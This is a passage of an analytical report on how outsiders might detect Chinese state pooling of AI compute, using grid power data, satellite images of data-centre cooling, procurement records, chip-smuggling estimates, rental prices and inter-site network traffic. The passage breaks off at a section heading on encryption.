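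The operators also have strong reason to remove the power swings, which can damage generators and destabilize the grid. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) notes that engineers designed local lines and transformers for smooth industrial loads. Some utilities now limit the swings. Southern Company, in the southeastern United States, allows a facility no more than 10 MW of variation at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, according to Cheerla. An unsmoothed training run on 100,000 H100s would exceed that limit several times over.

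Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies:

- **Software.** A program gives the chips pointless calculations whenever their power drops. The team's version slowed the real training by less than 5%.
- **Chip settings.** Nvidia's GB200 can hold its power above a chosen floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of the chip's rated power, this used 10.5% more energy.
- **Batteries or capacitors in the rack.** They charge while the chips wait and discharge while the chips calculate, so they waste little energy, but they cost more to install.

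*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software smoothing completely removed the training pulses on one large cluster. Nvidia has since built energy storage into its GB300 racks, according to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. China's older chips lack that hardware, but software smoothing doesn't need it.

A flat load is thus almost no evidence that a site isn't training. Any competent operator might smooth the load for ordinary engineering reasons, and a government trying to hide training would have another reason to do so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that power readings in general would probably be a poor guide to what chips are doing if a state were trying to deceive the people taking the readings.

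### Whose orders the machines follow

Who controls a site is the hardest thing to infer from its electricity use, but permits and official notices are more promising. A direct-connection approval or a building permit might name a new state company as the customer for a site that ByteDance or Alibaba had planned to use. A provincial notice might give one campus priority over others for scarce grid connections. Either would be stronger evidence of pooling than the entire monthly series of electricity statistics, although local governments already favor particular projects, and the company named on a permit may be a shell.

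If the power draw of two rival companies' data centers rose and fell in step for weeks, the data centers would almost certainly be working on the same training run. An observer could in theory detect this pattern, but only with fast measurements from both sites and only if neither operator smoothed its load. The pattern would look the same whether the companies had agreed to train a model together or were acting on orders from Beijing.

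## Satellite images of data centers

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. The cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the walls, where satellites can photograph it. Neither smoothing a site's power swings nor generating power on site makes this equipment smaller. Outsiders can therefore estimate a campus's size from satellite images without records from Chinese grid companies.

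### From a photograph to a number of chips

Researchers at Epoch AI usually start with a tip, such as a news story that places a data center in a particular county. They then look for cleared land or large new buildings in that area, using Google Earth and free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. The Sentinel-2 images are blurry but frequent. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers found a large patch of cleared ground and confirmed the match by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Chinese sites can be slightly harder to recognize because their substations are often indoors, with only the cables showing.

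To measure a site, the researchers buy sharper commercial images, ideally with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. At that resolution they can tell air-cooled chillers, boxes with many small fans on top, from cooling towers, which have a few large fans and remove heat by evaporating water. They then count the units and fans. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it predicts each unit's capacity from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. For example, one building at Google's Omaha data center has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow stated in a permit.

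The next step is to convert cooling into IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because power supplies and lights also give off heat. IT power then gives the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and the network)

For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI sets the second overhead at 1.74. A building with 100 MW of IT power would therefore hold about 57,000 chips rated at 1 kW. Multiplying this number by each chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the total in H100e.

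Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or half the model's prediction. The errors have been smaller where Epoch AI had another value for comparison, with predictions between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which means roughly 120 to 240 MW for a site estimated at 170 MW. But it also used the comparison values to tune the model, so errors on other sites could be larger.

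Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch AI's researchers once applied the cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings pose a different problem because they can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

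### How much of China the catalog covers

Epoch AI started its public catalog of data centers in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By September 16, 2026, the catalog covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*).

Coverage of China is much thinner. The Chinese entries include two Huawei campuses, at Horinger and Wuhu in the east, a campus in Ulanqab owned by the data center company VNET, and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing. Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100e, or 13% of the roughly 1.8 million inside China on ChinaTalk's figures. If Wuhu is about as big as Horinger, it would raise the share to 18%. By contrast, Everlyn and colleagues mapped over 1,000 Chinese data centers of all kinds, and note that published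 estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

These percentages understate how well the search covered very large campuses. Cottier and Bye searched China's major hubs for AI data centers and examined several of the top contenders in depth. They judged that only two of these, Wuhu and VNET's Ulanqab campus, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They would probably have found an operating campus of 290,000 H100e if it were in a known hub and used ordinary cooling.

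### Horinger, from cleared land to turning fans

The Horinger campus has three zones, and the builders demolished villages to make room for it. Epoch AI dates each stage from satellite images:

| Date | What the images show | IT power judged to be in operation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Workers clearing land in all three zones | 0 |
| February 2025 | Building 1 complete from outside; Building 4 still missing several cooling towers; shells of Buildings 2 and 5 | 0 |
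| June 2025 | Fans turning at Building 1 | 42 MW |
| March 2026 | Water vapor above Building 1; a crane still over Building 4 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Fans turning at Building 4 and cars parked in front | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5; Building 6 under construction | 170 MW |

A still satellite image can show that a cooling fan is turning because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. The blades move between those moments, which leaves colored ghost images around the fan. This is good evidence that the cooling system is on, but weaker evidence of how hard the chips are working, because the image doesn't show the fan's speed and engineers also run fans while testing a new building.

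Water vapor shows that a cooling tower is giving off warm, moist air. The absence of visible vapor is weaker evidence, because a plume that condenses on a cold day can be invisible on a dry, warm one. In March 2026 the researchers saw no vapor above Building 4, but the crane also gave them reason to think the building wasn't fully open. Parked cars are the weakest of the three signs, because they show only that people have come to work, and those people could be electricians still fitting out the building.

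Cottier and Bye also used cooling equipment to rule buildings out. The north zone has nearly identical three-story buildings but far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded that these buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded the whole zone. Counting buildings alone would have overestimated the campus's AI capacity.

Several important inputs did not come from images. The cooling equipment on the four finished AI buildings can support 286 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's catalog lists only 216 MW for them because about 76% of the rack space in the wider Horinger area is reportedly occupied. Satellite images cannot confirm that this occupancy rate applies to Huawei's own buildings.

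Building 2, the fourth of these buildings, looked finished in August but showed no sign of operation. Epoch AI expects it to open in late December 2026, allowing three months after the local government's completion notice for installing servers. According to Huawei's own documents, the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators. A possible expansion to 50 buildings has also been reported but not confirmed.

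Epoch AI also had to infer which chips were installed. Cottier and Bye started from Huawei's estimated sales, assumed four months between sale and installation, and estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The resulting interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents is wide partly because it combines errors in cooling, occupancy and chip type.

### The same megawatts with different chips

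Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has 169 MW of IT power, almost the same as Horinger. But Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that it has only 32,000 H100e, compared with Horinger's 81,000, because the researchers assume that Alibaba filled it with Nvidia H20s, which have a low H100e rating. Photographs of the roof can't show which chips are inside, and if the buildings held Huawei's chips at Horinger's ratio of H100e to IT power, the same chillers would imply about 80,000 H100e.

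Snow on the chillers in the Zhangbei images is an unusually good sign of idleness. On December 23, 2025, some chillers on two of the buildings had snow in their fan holes, while others were clear. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted the snow, so the researchers concluded that the snowy ones were off. They expected the upgrade of the last three buildings to finish in early January, and on that assumption they doubled their estimate of the site's operating power.

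Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* counts a building at VNET's Ulanqab campus as open three months after it looks structurally complete, to allow time for installing the servers. Applying this rule of thumb to four buildings, it estimates 221 MW and 123,000 H100e by December 2025. If chip deliveries were late, those buildings could have stood empty for months without changing the estimate, because the rule doesn't rely on signs of operation.

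People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that the first phase of VNET's Ulanqab cluster has been running since October 2024. But the satellite images from February 2025 show five buildings under construction, none with a complete roof, and Epoch AI dates the first opening to July 2025. The October 2024 date may refer to another building nearby; otherwise, one of the two dates is wrong by about nine months.

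The Ulanqab entry lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips but marks both as speculative. VNET is the landlord, and the satellite images show only its buildings. Information about what the machines do also comes mainly from VNET, which has described the campus as oriented toward large language models and said that it handles requests related to training.

| Site | IT power | Estimated H100e | Assumed chips | Main reason to think it is running | User |
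|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | Mostly Ascend 910C | Turning fans, vapor, cars | Probably various |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | Ascend 910C | Three-month rule after completion | ByteDance (speculative) |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | Nvidia H20 | Power and cooling in place | Alibaba (likely) |

### How small a site can be

All three campuses are far larger than 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100e, the usual figure for the size below which satellite detection becomes doubtful. That figure comes from a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed the only four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

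Four misses are weak evidence about small sites in general, because a program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The perfect score above 10 MW also calls for caution, because small samples easily produce perfect scores. A program that found only 74% of large facilities would have a 5% chance of finding ten out of ten, and even thirty out of thirty would be consistent with a true rate of about 90%. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and that governments may be able to find smaller sites.

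However, there is a physical reason to expect a limit around there. A 10 MW facility can fit in about 2,000 square meters but needs a bank of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which is unusual for such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A 0.1 MW data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

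The limit matters less for pooling than for an agreement that covered small clusters. The 290,000 H100e run needs about 610 MW at Horinger's ratio, so a government would have to spread it over more than 60 sites to stay below 10 MW at each. Clymer's result concerns facilities that nobody was trying to hide, and it can't be used to judge underground or underwater ones.

### Checking company announcements against photographs

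The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checks satellite images against companies' statements about their own sites. For example, the Emirati company Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day is consistent with the announcement, showing the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth.

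The next announcement was much less accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that workers had not yet finished laying the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Khazna also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the first phase to December 2026. If the October 2024 date for VNET's cluster came from the company, it deserves similar suspicion, although Chinese companies may have different reasons to exaggerate.

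The study's other case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where it identifies three substations. The local utility had put the first two at 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as big as the second, so it probably supplied another 150 MW, which the utility later confirmed. Estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from roughly 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW. That range is wider than Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4, even though Colossus is one of the most closely observed data centers in the world.

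Aerial photographs taken from a chartered plane in April 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, a number xAI had not volunteered. Its permits allowed 15 temporary turbines. After complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Equipment like this is especially easy to count from above because it stands outdoors in neat rows.

The Federation is more doubtful about finding unknown sites. Large data centers can look too generic to identify unless analysts already know the location, and nearby substations may serve another business. The Federation's study recommends satellite images mainly for following construction. A finished campus changes very little from outside, so the best time to learn about its interior is before the roof goes on, when the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders are planning.

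### Heat and radar

Thermal satellites could help tell a full building from an empty one. They measure infrared radiation, so a warm roof or chiller stands out from a cold one. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. One of the large fans in Omaha would be less than two pixels wide, but a bank of cooling equipment would be easy to see.

At Horinger, an analyst could compare similar buildings on the same winter night to check whether a quarter of the capacity is idle. Converting their temperatures into megawatts would be harder because wind and air temperature affect the reading, and cooling towers carry off much of the heat as water vapor instead of warming their surroundings. Epoch AI already uses thermal video from drones to judge whether some sites are operating, but flying a drone over a Huawei campus without Chinese permission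 isn't realistic.

Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. This would be more useful in Guizhou, where the sky is often overcast, than in dry Inner Mongolia. Radar can help date the clearing of land or the rise of a steel frame when ordinary images have gaps, but it cannot detect chips through a roof. The Federation treats both radar and thermal imaging of data centers as subjects for future research, so their accuracy for this purpose is uncertain.

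Neither sensor can reliably distinguish training from inference, because chips give off heat during both. A building that stays equally warm day and night might be somewhat more likely to be used for training, since people send fewer requests while they sleep, but operators also fill quiet hours with other jobs.

### Ten campuses in western China

Suppose satellites photograph ten campuses, each with 150 MW of IT power, spread over Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. At Horinger's ratio, they would together hold about 715,000 H100e, more than twice what the 10^27 FLOP run needs.

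Without pooling, the images would show buildings in several designs and at different stages, with cranes over some and turning fans on others. Such scenes are already common. People's Daily Online reports that one development zone in Ulanqab has 22 computing projects under construction and nearly 30,000 construction workers. Its streets include Apple, Alibaba and Huawei Boulevards. In the same city, the energy company Envision has finished what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026).

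If Beijing then requisitioned all ten campuses, the next set of images would look the same, with the chillers in place and the fans running. The chips, the tenants' contracts, the workload and the orders from Beijing are indoors or on paper, so the likelihood ratio of these images would be close to 1. Other evidence might fill some of these gaps. For example, procurement files for planned sites in Xinjiang named the chips the buyers wanted.

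Shared infrastructure could create a false impression of pooling. The Ulanqab zone is building a "zero-carbon" park in which the government develops wind and solar power collectively and distributes it to the individual computing centers. Satellite images would show rival companies' buildings connected to one power system, though each company would still run its own machines. A catalog entry that groups several buildings together is also weak evidence of pooling. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and have the same hardware owner or operator, but it notes that they may not be networked together.

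A new campus for the pooled effort would be much easier to see, and would probably be visible a year or more before it could train anything. VNET's first buildings in Ulanqab each took roughly a year from cleared land to operation, and Horinger's first took 20 months. Size alone would not show that a campus was part of a pooled effort. Epoch AI projects that VNET's site, which needs no pooling, will reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100e by September 2027, more than the worked example requires. DeepSeek is planning at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for its own site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That would be about 78,000 H100e at the speed Epoch AI assumes for the same chip at Horinger.

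The other nine campuses would be more informative. If the government diverted their chips to the new site, their finished buildings might stand for months with still fans and snow on their chillers. As an illustration, suppose the probability of seeing this at five rival companies' sites while one campus filled up quickly was 0.4 with pooling and 0.1 without it. That ratio of 4 would raise an analyst's confidence that pooling was happening from 5% to about 17%. The increase wouldn't be larger because empty buildings also have ordinary causes, such as late grid connections, speculative construction and American export controls.

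If the government linked the sites for a single training run, satellite images might show trenches being dug for new fiber. The trenches would disappear once filled, and ordinary network projects need them too.

New security measures might be the closest thing to visible evidence of state command. High-resolution images can show fences, gates and checkpoints. If guard posts appeared at several rival companies' campuses within the same few weeks, they would be hard to explain as commercial decisions. A change at only one campus would be much weaker evidence, since the company might have signed a military or government customer. Analysts can also misread security, as the American analysts did at Baotou.

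## Procurement records, chip deliveries and lost commercial capacity

Paperwork can provide some information that photographs can't about which chips a data center's owner has agreed to buy, and for whom. Chinese officials approve building projects in writing, public bodies advertise for suppliers, and listed companies tell shareholders about large orders.

### What the paperwork contains

The first record is usually an investment approval, for which a company tells a local authority what it wants to build, where, and at what cost. The buyer may later publish a tender inviting bids for equipment or computing services, and then an award notice naming the winner.

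These records can be very detailed. In *Hardwired Repression*, a study for the American nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) reviewed about 420,000 projects approved in Xinjiang, in China's far west, and picked out those that mentioned data centers. One contract, for a surveillance system at a vocational school, lists the price (796,900 yuan), the completion date and the processors in the school's ten new desktop computers.

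Analysts connect a procurement record with a site by starting a satellite search in the county named in the record. Company registries help identify the owners. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, combined such registries with more than 3,800 military and government procurement records in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It found 374 firms involved in the deals, some of them shell companies with one employee. Only about 540 of the records, or 14%, named the accelerator model.

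A tender shows what a buyer wanted, which may differ from what it received. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) includes a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two Nvidia A800s and ten gaming cards, but the tender had not yet led to a contract. Award notices can also be incomplete. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* matched Nvidia's Chinese partners to awards from military-linked buyers, but the records didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products. Buyers often include restricted chips in large mixed orders, which makes the chips harder to find.

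Public records are also least complete where most of the frontier compute is. China's commercial labs, not its government, develop the country's most capable models, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. ByteDance doesn't have to advertise for bids when it buys chips, and it doesn't file public accounts. Everlyn and colleagues note that several of the largest data center landlords have never listed on a stock exchange.

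The quantities in the public records are small. C4ADS found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. The largest contract that WireScreen documents is for the National University of Defense Technology's 474-node cluster, at 396 million yuan. If every node had eight accelerators, the cluster would have about 3,800, or 1.3% of the 290,000 H100e in the worked example. A state body that started buying at a hundred times this scale through ordinary tenders would be conspicuous. But if Beijing took over machines that private companies had already bought, there might be no tender.

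### The Xinjiang data centers

In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* used approvals, tenders and company filings to uncover a large construction program in China's western deserts. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 data centers in the last quarter of 2024. The companies behind them wanted more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, which they could not legally buy without a US license.

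About 70% of the planned computing power was to go in a single compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. That would be roughly 80,000 H100e, about as much as Huawei has at Horinger. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*.

Bloomberg's reporters also found construction under way in the desert at Yiwu, but learned little about what would go inside. Eight data center operators ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then canceled. An employee of one of the largest investors said that DeepSeek and other start-ups had shown interest, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. That investor planned to spend about 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) over two years. Bloomberg thought the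 full set of chips would cost billions of dollars on the black market.

None of the documents explained how the companies would get the chips, and Bloomberg found no evidence that China had collected 115,000 of them or could do so. People familiar with American investigations into chip smuggling hadn't heard of the project and didn't know of any network that could bring more than 100,000 banned processors to one place. Two former Biden administration officials estimated that there were about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in all of China.

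Some of this skepticism now looks too strong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 169,000 chips in 2024 alone, with a low estimate of 66,000. American prosecutors have since accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips. A network of nearly the required size may therefore have existed when Bloomberg's sources said they knew of none. That makes the Yiwu plan more feasible, but it isn't evidence that any chips reached Yiwu.

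Kondi later searched Xinjiang's records for 2024 and 2025 and found only chips below the export control limits. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bloomberg's findings, because Kondi searched for the Chinese term for "data center" and could have missed projects with names like "computing center".

The approvals are good evidence of ambition but weak evidence of pooling, even though one compound backed by the regional government would hold most of the chips. The evidence of pooling would be much stronger if the owners of all 39 projects transferred them to one state company, or if one buyer won the right to all their computing services.

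### Following the chips

Chip supply limits how large any pooled effort could be. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies are competing for Huawei's chips. ByteDance planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan on its Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend AI* (2025). Tencent and Alibaba also approached Huawei in April about new orders, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026).

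If Beijing redirected Huawei's chips to one project, the change would show up in deliveries but not in estimates of Huawei's total output. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba would all be waiting for chips that Huawei had already made, and their purchasing staff would know this.

Imports are harder to follow, partly because smugglers lie on customs forms. Analysts can compare the importing and exporting countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) treats the gap as a possible sign of smuggling. The gap shows roughly how much money was involved but not who received the servers.

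Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may or may not be in China. Most seizures are much smaller. In October 2026, Malaysia stopped $12.2 million worth of AI servers that a shipper had declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS (2026) found in trade data for 2023–25 were worth $13.4 million in total.

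Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** It adds up the alleged cases, which come to almost 300,000 H100e, discounts them for doubtful claims, and scales up for smuggling that nobody detected. This gives about 530,000 H100e.
- **Chips on sale in China.** It multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the amount each one probably sells. This gives about 700,000 H100e.

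The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be from 10% to 80%.

Even the low end of that interval would be enough for the 10^27 FLOP run, and outsiders don't know who holds most of these chips, so an analyst can't rule out a pooled effort by adding up the chips of known companies. But the chips seem to be widely scattered. In 2024 journalists found dozens of sellers, many of whom handled only dozens of chips a month, and one said companies typically ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Beijing would need a long time to assemble a frontier cluster from holdings this small, unless some buyers are much larger than the known cases suggest.

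### DeepSeek's order for 160,000 chips

DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia is hard for an analyst to interpret. The cluster would be one of the largest known to use Huawei chips, but TechNode reports that DeepSeek wants it for inference and currently has no plans to train on it.

DeepSeek has tried to train on Huawei hardware but still relies on Nvidia for training, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*. It also needs more inference capacity. CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reports that a shortage of high-end compute limits how many requests DeepSeek's V4-Pro model can handle, and that the company expects to cut the model's price once Huawei's new systems arrive in volume.

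But the 950DT suits both training and inference, and Huawei designed it with training in mind. Its Atlas 950 system links up to 8,192 of these chips, so DeepSeek would need about 20 such systems. Training one model across all 20 would require fast links between them, and inference could do without most of those links. Buying enough network equipment to join the whole site into one machine would therefore be better evidence of DeepSeek's intentions than the stated purpose, which it could change after the chips arrived.

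Delivery times could also show whether DeepSeek is getting priority over other customers. Its order may take more than a year to fill, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), because Huawei has other customers and a shortage of memory and other parts limits its 2026 output of the 950DT to a few hundred thousand chips. The data center may not begin partial operations until late 2027 or early 2028, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports. If Huawei delivered all 160,000 chips by next spring while ByteDance and Tencent waited, DeepSeek would have been given priority. Beijing could have made that decision, but Huawei could also have chosen to favor a famous customer.

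Bloomberg reported the order, citing unnamed people, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. An analyst who relied only on tenders would have missed it. Even if the report is accurate and DeepSeek uses the chips for training, one company buying its own chips isn't pooling. The chips would also provide only 78,000 H100e, about a quarter of what the worked example requires.

### What other users would lose

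Requisition would have a more specific effect, because the government would be taking chips for one project from customers who were already using them. The 290,000 H100e would be about 16% of the 1.8 million inside China. Those customers would have to rent machines elsewhere, serve fewer requests or postpone their own training runs.

Rental prices would probably react first. A simple model relates the increase to the share of supply that disappears, *s*, and the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is how many percent demand falls when the price rises by 1%:

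new price ÷ old price = (1 − *s*)^(−1/*e*)

With *s* at 0.16, prices would rise by 19% if *e* is 1 and by 42% if *e* is 0.5. Both elasticities are illustrative, and the model assumes all the chips belong to one market.

The actual market in 2026 has already had a larger increase. The monthly rent for an H100 server in the region around Beijing rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, or 48%, according to CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu have all raised their cloud prices this year, some by more than 30%, as Economic Daily reports in *一场席卷产业链的供需博弈* (2026). Rising prices alone are therefore almost useless as a sign of requisition. The effect on quantities is more helpful:

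| Public series | Requisition without full payment | Ordinary shortage caused by demand |
|---|---|---|
| Rents in China | Rise, perhaps suddenly | Rise |
| Rents abroad | Rise less, if at all | Rise too |
| Cloud companies' AI sales | Fall or stall at several rivals together | Keep growing |
| Rental firms' profits | Fall as they lose machines | Rise |
| Limits on AI services | Tighten at several rivals within weeks | Tighten where demand is highest |
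| Model releases | Slip at several rivals together | May slip, but less uniformly |

On most of these measures, 2026 looks like an ordinary shortage. 中金在线's *GPU租赁价格再上调！算力供需缺口持续扩大 融资客提前埋伏这8股* (2026) reports that H100 rents also rose outside China and that the foreign cloud company Nebius announced an average increase of about 20% from October 1, its second of the year. Alibaba's AI cloud business grew 53% in its latest quarter. Two of the Chinese rental firms that CFi.CN mentions, Sharetronic and Litong Electronics, more than quadrupled their profits. These companies would have had less to sell if Beijing had been taking their machines without compensation.

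Alibaba's next results could be more ambiguous. Its chief executive has warned that AI cloud growth may slow to between 30% and 45% until the company's own chips ship (Sean 2026, *Alibaba Cloud*). A chip delay would be an ordinary reason for a slowdown, but Alibaba could give the same reason if Beijing had redirected the chips. An analyst should then check whether Tencent and Baidu slowed in the same quarter, and look at their capital spending. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group expects China's AI investment to double this year to 932 billion yuan, so if sales stalled at several companies while this money kept flowing, that would need an explanation.

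Averages can hide a loss of large clusters. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* describes simultaneous surpluses and shortages that vary by chip, region and time. If the government took the big, modern clusters, a start-up might still easily rent eight old chips while a developer seeking 10,000 new ones found none. H100 rental prices are also an imperfect guide to total supply, because American action against smuggling could raise them even as Huawei's deliveries grew.

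Late model releases would be the loss most visible to outsiders, but also the hardest to interpret, because a national chip shortage could also delay several developers at once. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of missing a planned release date. If their delays are independent, all five will be late about once in 3,000 cases. If a shortage raises each developer's chance to 60%, all five will be late about once in 13. Chinese developers also seldom commit to firm dates, so outsiders may not know that a model is late. In September, Everlyn and colleagues still described GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, from two rival Chinese labs, as the latest in a run of striking releases.

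Some of these series are published too slowly to catch a run in progress. If Beijing took the chips on October 1, a 100-day run would finish in early January. Alibaba reported its September-quarter results in November, so with the same delay its December-quarter results would arrive in February. Chip rents and limits on AI services can change within days. Outsiders can track some of the limits by sending regular test requests to several companies' models and recording how often the requests fail or slow down.

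The effects would also be much smaller if the government took idle machines or paid rent. At November's rent, 290,000 H100s in eight-chip servers would cost about 11 billion yuan for 100 days, a little over 1% of this year's expected AI investment. Other customers would still lose capacity, but the rental firms' sales and profits would rise, as they do when demand is strong.

The Chinese army's logistics force already rents processor time from the company Paratera under a 20-million-yuan contract, according to WireScreen. Renting leaves no chip shipment to trace, so an analyst would have to look for the customer's name in the rental firms' filings. The size of an order alone would not stand out, since Sharetronic recently won orders worth 37.5 billion yuan. It would be much more unusual for several rival firms to report large orders from the same state customer.

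## Network traffic between sites

If Beijing linked several companies' data centers to train one model, the sites would have to exchange data throughout training. Someone monitoring the cables between them might be able to tell which sites were working together, which a photograph can't show. A single new campus would produce no such traffic, and requisitioned clusters working on separate jobs would produce very little.

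### Why the sites have to exchange data

Engineers can divide a training run between sites in two main ways. In data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. Each site computes slightly different changes to the model's internal numbers, or parameters, so the sites average their changes after every step to keep the copies identical. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds only some of the model's layers. It passes its results to the site with the next layers, which sends corrections back.

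If two sites use data parallelism to train a model with one trillion parameters and send two bytes per parameter, each exchange transfers 2 TB, or 16 terabits, in each direction.

- An exchange every 10 seconds needs 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6 terabits per second (Tbps).
- If each step takes 10 seconds, an exchange every 100 steps needs 16 ÷ 1,000 = 0.016 Tbps, or 16 gigabits per second (Gbps).

These averages assume that the chips keep calculating while the data travels. If they stopped to wait, a 1.6 Tbps link would add 10 seconds to every 10-second step and halve the training speed. To keep the slowdown below 5%, the transfer would have to finish in about half a second, which requires 32 Tbps. MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* gives a higher figure of at least 100 Tbps for connecting data centers with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

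The calculation leaves out compression and network overhead, and it covers only two sites. With ten sites and a standard averaging method, each site would send 3.6 TB per exchange.

Distance between sites need not slow training much. NVIDIA says the delay between regions is often 20 milliseconds or more, which is small compared with a 10-second training step. Chinese engineers have already kept training close to full speed over moderate distances. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 3% loss of speed with 1,024 chips in two data centers 120 km apart. China Telecom has also trained a model with 177 billion parameters on 1,024 chips over 500 km of fiber, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*.

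### What encryption leaves visible

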